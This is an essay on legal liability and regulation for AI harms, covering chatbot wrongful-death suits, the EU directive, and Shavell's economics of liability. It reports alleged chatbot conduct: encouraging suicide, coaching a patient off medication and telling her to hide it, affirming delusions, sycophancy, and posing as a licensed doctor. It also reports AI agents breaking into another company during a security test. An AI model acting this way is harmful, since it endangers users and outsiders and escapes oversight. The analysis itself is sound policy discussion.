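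A suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, shows how a plaintiff might identify a safer design. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day schedule for her to come off her seizure medicine and encouraged her to keep it from her doctors, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI's published rules for its models include a firm limit against reproducing copyrighted text, which users can't override, but give lower priority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. The parents' lawyers argue that if OpenAI could build a hard limit for copyright, it could have built one for prescriptions. OpenAI calls the case heartbreaking and says it has since discontinued the model. No court has yet tested the allegations.

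Whether software is a "product" matters because product law imposes strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from certain defects even if it took reasonable care. Someone harmed by a service, such as poor medical treatment, generally has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. American courts have traditionally thought of products as physical objects. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the publisher of a mushroom guide after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court suggested in passing that software might be treated differently if it failed to do its job. Chatbots are software, but they mostly do harm through words, as the mushroom guide did.

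OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service". If a court accepted that description and ruled that ChatGPT is not a product, plaintiffs could still sue for negligence, though they would have to show that OpenAI was careless, which is harder than showing that ChatGPT was defective. In California's litigation over social media, a judge ruled that the platforms were not products for product-liability purposes but let negligence claims continue. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in predicting that the description would decide the matter if a court accepted it.

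### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become attached to characters on Character.AI, an app where people chat with AI personas created by users. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court.

*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) sets out the allegations of Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother. She claims that after Setzer mentioned suicidal thoughts, a character kept returning to the subject. She argues that Character.AI designed its characters to seem human, knew that minors were especially susceptible to such characters, and built the app to hold their attention. She also alleges that Google contributed money, staff and technology, helping to create the defective product. Her claims included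 strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and violations of Florida's consumer-protection statute.

Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot was a service and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused and let most of the claims go ahead (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*).

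Lawyers disagree about whether Conway decided that the Character.AI chatbot was a product. National Law Review's commentary says she did. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, considers the question still open. Both readings have some basis. Conway accepted that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's complaints about the app's design, but not those about the ideas its characters expressed. However, she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, and her decision doesn't bind other courts. She also allowed Character.AI to raise its users' First Amendment rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

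In early 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several similar ones (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The agreement came about 15 months after Garcia sued and nearly two years after her son's death, and the parties did not disclose the terms. Character.AI also stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, one of the new safety measures listed in RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). The litigation seems to have won something for the families and probably helped change the product. But because the case settled before a jury heard it, no court decided whether the design was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death, so the next family has to argue both points from the beginning.

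### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for help with his studies in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide the following April, and in August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become, but the company let them continue because it put engagement ahead of safety. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to get ahead of its competitors.

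In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. The company argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT urging Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back several years (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

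This dispute over causation may be the hardest part of the case for both sides. California courts generally ask whether a defect was a substantial factor in causing harm, which need not be the only factor. Earlier suicidal thoughts therefore don't defeat the claim, though they give a jury a reason to doubt it. OpenAI could cite the repeated referrals as evidence that its safeguards worked, while the family could argue from them that OpenAI's systems detected the danger but continued the conversation.

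More suits soon followed Raine. In November 2025, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked for eight suits to be handled jointly. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four of them also rely on a California law that makes it a crime to aid or encourage a suicide, since breaking a criminal law can help prove negligence. The petition, filed with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists what the plaintiffs consider design defects: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, sycophancy (a tendency to agree with and flatter the user), prompts to keep talking, and availability at all hours.

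On 3 February 2026 the judge coordinated twelve cases, including Raine. OpenAI had supported the request, and the Raines had opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases, including arguments over whether the claims were legally sound, until a trial judge took charge. Coordination avoids inconsistent rulings and repeated work, but it made the Raines wait. New cases were still joining the proceeding in October 2026, more than a year after the Raines sued.

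One of the twelve involves a victim who was not the chatbot's user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge let the two suits proceed in parallel without ruling on whether OpenAI was responsible, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

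### State governments and a bankrupt defendant

States can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania asked a state court to stop Character.AI from practising medicine without a licence. A state investigator had opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and described symptoms of depression to a character called Emilie. The character replied that it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie more than 45,500 times by mid-April, according to TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*.

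The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on the state's Medical Practice Act. Under that statute the state doesn't need to show that anyone was injured, so it avoids the causation problem in Raine. The remedy is an order to stop, which would bind only one company and compensate nobody. A month after the state sued, White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that characters on five other sites had also given him false Pennsylvania licence numbers.

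Eight states, from Arizona to West Virginia, sued OpenAI in their own courts in October, as Florida had done in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight mainly accuse the company of deception, for promoting its products as safe while knowing that they could encourage violence and suicide or give dangerous medical advice. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite rogue AI agents too, referring to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents. Deception claims are convenient because they are familiar and don't depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a product. But a competitor that made fewer promises about safety would be harder to sue for deception.

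Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", but lawsuits were only part of the company's problems. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely because staff and computing cost far more than it earned from advertising and subscriptions, as Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* explains. Google had also hired its founders. The bankruptcy therefore does not prove that liability destroys AI companies.

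Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what can happen to people with claims against an AI company. Bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits and leaves plaintiffs to seek payment alongside other creditors, although governments can continue suits that enforce public-safety laws. Character.AI estimated its assets and its debts at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026). Disney hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and offered $20 million for a licence to the technology. It is expected to pay those employees $180 million over three years. Officials from 41 states objected that the hiring had deterred other bidders. The judge let the sale process continue but did not approve legal releases that would have protected Disney and the former employees from claims.

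In early December Character.AI chose a new company, Smirks and Pangs, to buy the app for $24.7 million in cash, excluding the accounts and data of users under 18 (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). State attorneys general then asked the court to postpone the approval hearing by a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). The two deals together would bring in $44.7 million for all the creditors to share. Having Google as a defendant as well may have mattered a lot for families who sued.

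### The European directive and the AI LEAD Act

The European Union has settled by legislation some questions that American judges are still deciding. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Member states must write the new rules into national law.

The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or on the company's servers. Its preamble mentions AI systems. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. Liability is strict, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically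 recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that the owner did not use professionally.

Suppose a German teenager suffers a psychiatric breakdown after months of conversation with a chatbot that went on sale in 2027. The family would not have to show that the chatbot was a product or that the company was careless. If they presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, they could ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, while protecting its trade secrets.

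The family would still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the court would presume a defect if the company failed to disclose the evidence, the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction caused the harm. If technical complexity still made the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the family might need to show only that it was likely, and the court would then presume it. The company could try to rebut any of these presumptions. It could also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless national law excludes that defence.

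These rules make European law more generous to plaintiffs than American law in only some respects. American plaintiffs can already demand extensive internal documents, so the disclosure rule mostly brings Europeans closer to what Americans have. American juries can also award much larger sums. The presumptions go further than American law usually does, and would help most with the causation problem in Raine. The directive's preamble excludes information as such, including the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. As in America, a company might argue that a chatbot's harmful advice was information, and courts would then have to distinguish the software from the text it produced.

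In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. Companies that deploy someone else's system could also be liable if they substantially modified or deliberately misused it. The federal and state governments could sue too, and developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability. States could keep stronger protections. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so any new version will need another Democratic sponsor.

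### Are the laws on the books enough?

The International Center for Law & Economics argues that agencies and courts already have "enormous authority and power" to punish people who misuse AI. The record mostly supports this for false advertising. Existing law can also compensate small, clear losses. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its website chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The ruling came about 15 months after he bought his ticket.

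For serious injuries, the best evidence on the same side is Garcia, in which a mother with no AI statute to rely on got past a motion to dismiss and two companies settled. The defences many people expected to stop such cases have not yet done so. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply to ChatGPT, and even social media companies can no longer count on it. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a multimillion-dollar verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. She held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment prevented liability for harmful design features. Meta expects to win on appeal.

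If it does, AI companies will gain a stronger free-speech argument, and perhaps a better one than Meta's, because a court can separate Instagram's design from the posts people see there more easily than it can separate a chatbot's flattering manner from its sentences. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* presents the concern that creators will hold back if a jury can make them pay for harm that almost always involves only a tiny fraction of their audience. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, replies that even if the output is speech, the Constitution doesn't protect all speech, and some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

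The strongest evidence on the other side is how little the courts have decided. A settlement with secret terms gives other companies very little guidance on what the law requires, and the Raines have waited more than a year without a ruling on whether ChatGPT was defective. Plaintiffs haven't always won when a court has reached the merits. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in June 2023 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI almost two years later, partly because the company had warned users about errors and partly because the journalist had not believed the story. That may well be the right result, since Walters could show no damage, but it means that a false accusation from a chatbot often won't lead to compensation.

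Some injuries may also fall outside product liability. According to the first of Mondaq's articles, a federal court in New York dismissed a gambler's addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings in December 2025, holding that state law requires a physical injury. Three of the eight plaintiffs in the original ChatGPT petition are living users who allege psychological harm. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California, where they sued, but a New Yorker with the same experience might have no product-liability claim.

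## When paying for harm afterwards is not enough

Even if American courts settled every open question in favour of injured users, lawsuits would prevent harm only where the prospect of paying damages makes a company more careful beforehand. A company that expects to compensate misled customers has a reason to mislead fewer of them. That reason weakens when the possible harm is far larger than the company's assets, because the company cannot pay more than it has. This is the main economic argument for rules that apply before a product is released.

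### Shavell's four considerations

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when a society should control a danger through liability after harm and when through safety regulation. His answer depends on whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. These factors apply both to a chatbot that misinforms a customer about a refund and to a model that helps criminals shut down hospitals and banks across a country.

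A developer usually knows more than an official about how its model behaves and what it would cost to improve. Liability lets the developer decide how much care to take, while a regulator has to write rules for companies it understands less well. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumes that the regulator knows the average danger but not each company's own, so it sets one standard for all. That standard makes the safer companies take too much care and lets the more dangerous ones take too little. This is a serious problem for chatbots, whose uses range from homework to medical advice. It is probably less serious for frontier models, since only a few companies train them, and regulation does better in Shavell's model when companies pose similar risks. Officials may also know things about a cyberattack that a developer doesn't, such as which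 power stations have weak defences.

The company behind the chatbot can almost certainly afford a refund, but Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that it might not be able to afford a long series of wrongful-death claims. A nationwide cyberattack could easily cost more than the developer owns.

A misled customer knows which company to sue and probably has a transcript, but the loss may be too small to be worth a lawsuit. Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that even if a precaution costs a hundredth of the harm it would prevent, a company has no reason to take it when the harm is smaller than the cost of suing, because nobody will sue. Class actions and the Federal Trade Commission can help when many people lose a little each. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may never discover which model the criminals used, and if it does, the developer will blame the criminals.

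Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, litigants' time and the other costs of a lawsuit come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. These costs arise mostly after someone has been harmed, though, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. Inspecting every company to prevent occasional bad advice from a chatbot would be wasteful. But inspecting a handful of frontier developers would cost little compared with the damage from a national cyberattack.

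Liability therefore suits the chatbot fairly well. In the cyberattack case, the developer may well be unable to pay for the harm or may never be sued, which favours regulation, but officials' limited knowledge counts against it. Shavell thought existing practice broadly followed this pattern, with courts handling ordinary accidents and governments directly regulating major hazards to health and the environment. The same reasoning can be applied to AI without a special theory of what AI is.

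### A company that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay in full "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in damage, but the utility can lose only what it has. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk, or spend too little on safety.

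His formal model turns this into a short formula:

expected payment = chance of an accident × chance of being sued × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The expected loss to society is $200 million a year. Suppose too that the developer could remove the danger by spending $50 million a year on testing and security. That spending would be worthwhile for society, because each dollar would prevent four dollars of expected harm.

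If the developer has $20 billion to lose and is certain to be sued, it expects to pay only $20 million a year, so it would save $30 million by skipping the precaution. The table shows how the result depends on the developer's wealth.

| Developer's assets | Most it could pay | Expected payment per year | Worth spending $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $20 million | $20,000 | No |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 million | No |
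| $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 million | Breaks even |
| Over $1 trillion | $200 billion (the full harm) | $200 million | Yes |

A company worth over $1 trillion, such as Microsoft or Alphabet, could in principle pay for all the harm it caused, so liability should give it the right incentive. But its market value reflects the profits investors expect, and could collapse after a catastrophe. A large company can also put risky work into a subsidiary or buy it from a small supplier, in which case victims may be able to reach only the smaller firm's assets. Even a very rich company will skip the precaution if it thinks it will probably escape paying. If it puts its chance of having to pay at one in five, its expected payment falls from $200 million to $40 million.

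A small developer of open models, which anyone can download and modify, is in the opposite position. With $20 million in assets, it expects to pay $20,000 a year, and it couldn't afford the $50 million precaution anyway. Making it liable for more would change nothing, because it would already lose all its assets if the harm occurred. Users may also be able to remove some of its precautions. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin describe an experiment in which MIT researchers spent roughly $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. A developer can't recall copies of an open model, so its most important decisions come before release. These problems are less worrying while small developers' models remain well behind the most capable ones.

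*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution* (2006) explains that a company unable to pay for all the harm it might cause may also prefer precautions that make an accident less likely over ones that limit the damage. Suppose that an emergency shutdown system would reduce the damage from $200 billion to $100 billion. Society's expected losses would fall by $100 million a year, but the developer with $20 billion would gain nothing, because either accident would bankrupt it.

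The choice of legal rule can help somewhat. Shavell shows that negligence can give a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose the $50 million precaution only halves the chance of disaster, and the developer has $60 billion. Without the precaution, it expects to pay $60 million in damages. Under strict liability, the precaution would bring its total expected cost to $80 million, made up of $50 million for the precaution and $30 million in damages, so it refuses. Under negligence, it would pay only the $50 million, so it agrees. The developer with $20 billion would refuse under either rule, because it expects to pay only $20 million without the precaution. Negligence also works only if a court can say what proper care would have been, which is hard for a new technology.

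This arithmetic assumes that companies care only about what they might have to pay. Managers also care about their reputations and the people they might harm, and some would spend the $50 million regardless. Customers may also leave a company after an accident. These are reasons to expect more caution than the table implies. But their strength varies between companies, and a careful developer may have to compete with a careless one.

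### Harm to people who are not customers

Even a developer with unlimited money may have too little reason to protect people who never use its product. If a chatbot often gives customers bad advice and they notice, they'll use it less or pay less for it. Shavell points out that if customers were perfectly informed, this pressure would make companies careful even without liability. Real customers know much less, but the market still gives companies some reason to protect them.

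A hospital that criminals attack with the help of a model has no similar protection, because it has no subscription to cancel. The features that helped the criminals, such as skill at finding flaws in software, may be ones that paying customers like. Cheap access and few refusals might also please customers while increasing the danger to everyone else. The hospital is in the same position as a pedestrian hit by a car or someone living downstream from a chemical plant.

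Liability is therefore more important for strangers than for customers, but strangers often find it harder to sue. They have no contract with the developer, and American courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence to a stranger who has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. An attack on a payment system could cost thousands of shops several days of sales, and many of them might have no claim against the developer, however wealthy it is.

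The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son allegedly killed her after ChatGPT confirmed his delusions, has at least an identifiable defendant and a record of the conversation, but victims of a cyberattack may have neither. If harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people, a developer can expect to avoid paying for most of it. Shavell notes that courts could in theory correct for this by raising damages. If only half of those responsible pay, each should pay double. But a company with $20 billion can lose no more than that, so doubling the damages for a $200 billion harm to $400 billion would not deter it any further.

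### Models that nobody has bought

Developers often use their own models internally before releasing them, and sometimes use models they never plan to release. They might use a model to write code, run experiments or test the security of other systems. Most consumer-protection and product-liability law barely applies here, because there is no sale and no buyer to deceive, and a claim over a defective product generally requires that a company supplied the product to someone. If an internal model damages an outsider's computers, the outsider may still be able to sue for negligence, but ordinary consumer product law doesn't give anyone a reason to check the model first.

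This problem has already come up in practice. The July break-in at Hugging Face was carried out mainly by an internal OpenAI model that the company says was "not intended for public release", according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation. OpenAI told European regulators about the break-in. But the EU's AI Act covers models placed on the European market, and it is uncertain how far it applies to a model that a company uses only internally. A model that OpenAI released during the incident also took part, which made it easier to argue that the company had to report it. LawAI warns that a future incident involving only internal models might go unreported.

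California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. However, LawAI says that a developer has to summarise only the assessments it chooses to carry out, so it can reveal less by investigating less. Developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, which will often exclude cases where an agent escapes from a test and attacks another company's computers.

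Computer-crime law might fill part of the gap. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and LawAI thinks there is a respectable argument for applying it to a developer whose AI agents break into them. Courts would first have to decide what counts as intent when no employee ordered the attack. LawAI wants prosecutors to test the argument and Congress to amend the act to cover developers who recklessly cause such break-ins. The penalty would still come after the harm, but fear of prosecution might influence managers who know their company can't pay damages.

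Shavell's framework helps explain why internal use is a good candidate for regulation. One advantage of liability is that victims notice harm and bring it to court, so the government doesn't have to look for it. When a company uses a model internally, nobody outside may know of a problem until it is serious. Arbel and colleagues argue that oversight should therefore begin during research and development, and that lawsuits should continue alongside it. They stress that models acquire abilities their designers didn't program and may not expect. If testing were required only at the point of sale, it would come too late to catch a danger that arises during training.

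### Could insurance fill the gap?

Requiring developers to carry insurance would, in principle, solve the problem in the table. If the developer with $20 billion has to insure against the full $200 billion loss, a fair premium is $200 million a year. Taking the $50 million precaution would remove the danger and therefore the premium, so the developer would take it. The developer wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it could never be made to bear.

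The value of compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can tell how careful a developer is. Shavell shows that if they can't, the insurance may make matters worse. A fully insured company whose premium doesn't reflect its behaviour has no financial reason to take care, whereas an uninsured one risks losing its assets. He contrasts safety equipment, which insurers can easily check, with how well a utility trains its staff, which they can't. With AI, an insurer could confirm that a developer keeps its model on isolated computers, but would struggle to judge how much a safety test reduced the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

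Insurers would also have to be willing to sell the policy. They set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. They also prefer many small, independent risks, but one flaw in a popular model could lead thousands of businesses to make claims at once. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general business policies. Requiring $200 billion of cover would probably shut out all but the largest companies. Requiring perhaps $1 billion would be more realistic. That wouldn't cover the worst losses, but it would pay victims of smaller accidents and give insurers a reason to inspect developers.

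Requiring developers to hold large assets has a similar drawback. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners with less who would willingly pay for the expected harm. In AI, such a rule would protect the biggest companies from smaller competitors. Making wealthy investors or parent companies share the liability seems more promising where they have real control over the developer, and it wouldn't keep independent firms out of the market.

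The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a different remedy, in which a court adds punitive damages for catastrophic risk when a developer causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse. Suppose that the $20 billion developer has a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing a $100 million accident through the same weakness that could cause the $200 billion one. The catastrophic damage it would be unable to pay for averages $180 million a year. A court could charge it for that by adding $9 billion in punitive damages to each smaller accident, because a 1 in 50 chance of paying $9 billion also averages $180 million a year. The developer could pay that much, and would now find the precaution worthwhile.

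This method is ingenious, and it makes the developer pay while it still has money. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. The award in this example is ninety times the compensation. The method also works only if smaller accidents happen first, because punitive damages imposed after the catastrophe would come too late to matter.

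### The nuclear precedent

The nuclear industry has faced this problem since the 1950s. Private companies were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers wouldn't offer enough cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since extended to 2065. The operator of a large nuclear plant must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to about $166 million for each reactor. Together, these provide roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider what else victims need. After a serious accident, victims don't have to prove that the operator was careless.

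Price-Anderson makes compensation more certain and gives companies a reason to watch one another, because each may have to pay for another's accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which cost the insurers about $71 million, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. A similar pool for AI might encourage developers to share safety information, but it would have far fewer members. Six frontier developers would each have to contribute about $33 billion to cover a $200 billion harm, while nuclear operators risk $166 million per reactor.

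The scheme gives operators only a weak incentive to take care. An operator with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $200 billion accident would have an expected contribution of about $166,000 a year for each reactor, apart from its insurance. In an accident it would also lose a plant worth billions, which is a stronger incentive. Congress never relied on these incentives alone. A company needs a federal licence before it can operate a reactor, and government inspectors visit throughout the reactor's life.

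Japan's experience suggests that removing the cap on liability wouldn't be enough. Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima plant liable without limit, but the company could not cover the cost of the 2011 disaster, which the government estimated in 2016 at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. The government had to support the company financially and take control of it. Under Price-Anderson, insurance supplements regulation, so anyone who proposes the same system for AI would need some other reason to leave the regulation out.

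### Does liability discourage useful products?

Critics of broader liability worry that it would deter developers from releasing useful products. Lawsuits had this effect in the 1980s, when they drove most American manufacturers of a whooping-cough vaccine out of the market and Congress feared shortages. A vaccine also protects people who don't take it, but its maker can't charge them for the benefit. If the maker has to pay for every injury but is paid for only part of the benefit, it may stop making a product that does far more good than harm. Openly released AI models may be in a similar position, because their developers give them away and other people get most of the value.

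Uncertain law can have the same effect. Shavell notes that when courts misjudge what counts as proper care, companies may take more care than is worthwhile to guard against a wrong decision. For this reason, Jeremy Howard may be right to fear that only businesses with large legal teams could afford to build general-purpose models. His objection is especially strong against holding a developer responsible for any crime someone commits with its model.

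But rules before release can discourage useful products, and companies must pay to comply even if their products never hurt anyone. In Shavell's 1983 model, combining rules with liability usually works best, because the prospect of lawsuits lets the regulator set a lower standard than it otherwise would and gives unusually dangerous companies a reason to do more than the rules require. Liability is enough by itself if a company is certain to pay for the harm in full, but it adds nothing if the company is very unlikely to pay, so the regulator then has to set the same standard it would without liability.

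In 1986 Congress limited lawsuits against the makers of childhood vaccines and set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without going to court. This was fairly safe because the FDA already had to approve every vaccine. An AI developer that submitted to serious testing before release would have a reasonable case for similar protection. Without that testing, the protection would remove the one incentive the law now gives the developer to prevent harm.

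## Whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies

The case for testing models before release depends on the possibility that a model could do more damage than its developer could pay for. Anyone who thinks AI is harmless will reject that possibility, so the dispute is over a question of fact. Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for expecting AI to follow the course of earlier technologies in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By the end of 2026 there was a good deal of evidence to compare with their predictions, and those about how quickly AI would change the economy had held up better than those about how dangerous it would be.

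### From capability to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of a method, such as the large language model, the development of products that use it, and people's first use of those products. Diffusion, their word for the wider spread of a technology, can also require firms to reorganise and laws and habits to change. In an example from Narayanan's slides, language models made AI code editors possible, individuals then began creating simple apps with them, and software might later become extremely personalised. A sudden advance in the models does little for the economy until these later steps have happened.

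"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent. Productivity statistics showed little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people.

Diffusion is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The software company Epic sold hospitals a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was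 whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data effectively included the answer.

A system can also be capable without being reliable. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and data, but it took more than two decades because companies could not safely let cars learn from unlimited mistakes on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same difficulty wherever errors have serious consequences or an organisation's knowledge isn't written down. For this reason they distrust test scores as a guide to economic effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it can practise law.

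The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Much of this spread has bypassed institutions. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool holds meetings, pays millions of dollars and trains its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just open ChatGPT. In one study, 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

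These surveys count people who have used AI, a measure Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned against relying on. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, or an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could take an entire tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. That is a fair point about political power, but hours seem more informative about the productivity of a whole economy.

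The two sides also disagree about which users matter. The AI Futures Project cares most about governments, militaries and above all the AI companies themselves, which face few obstacles to using their own latest models. It expects these companies to use AI to build better AI, which then builds even better AI (recursive self-improvement). In 2025 it predicted that this would begin in two to ten years. It also doubts that slow learning is a permanent limit. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken decades because current AI learns inefficiently from data.

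Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a better design would not remove bottlenecks outside the system, such as the difficulty of reforming institutions. They say neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis, because it concerns effects on society, not technical progress. This makes the thesis harder to refute with news about models, but it can still be tested against adoption data. But national adoption figures can't resolve the dispute over recursive self-improvement, because that would happen inside a handful of companies.

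For the wider economy, the figures from 2026 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. In US Census Bureau surveys, about 18% of firms said they used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach half of all firms in 2031. That is only a rough guide, because technologies rarely spread at a constant rate, but it does not suggest that AI is suddenly transforming the economy. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier.

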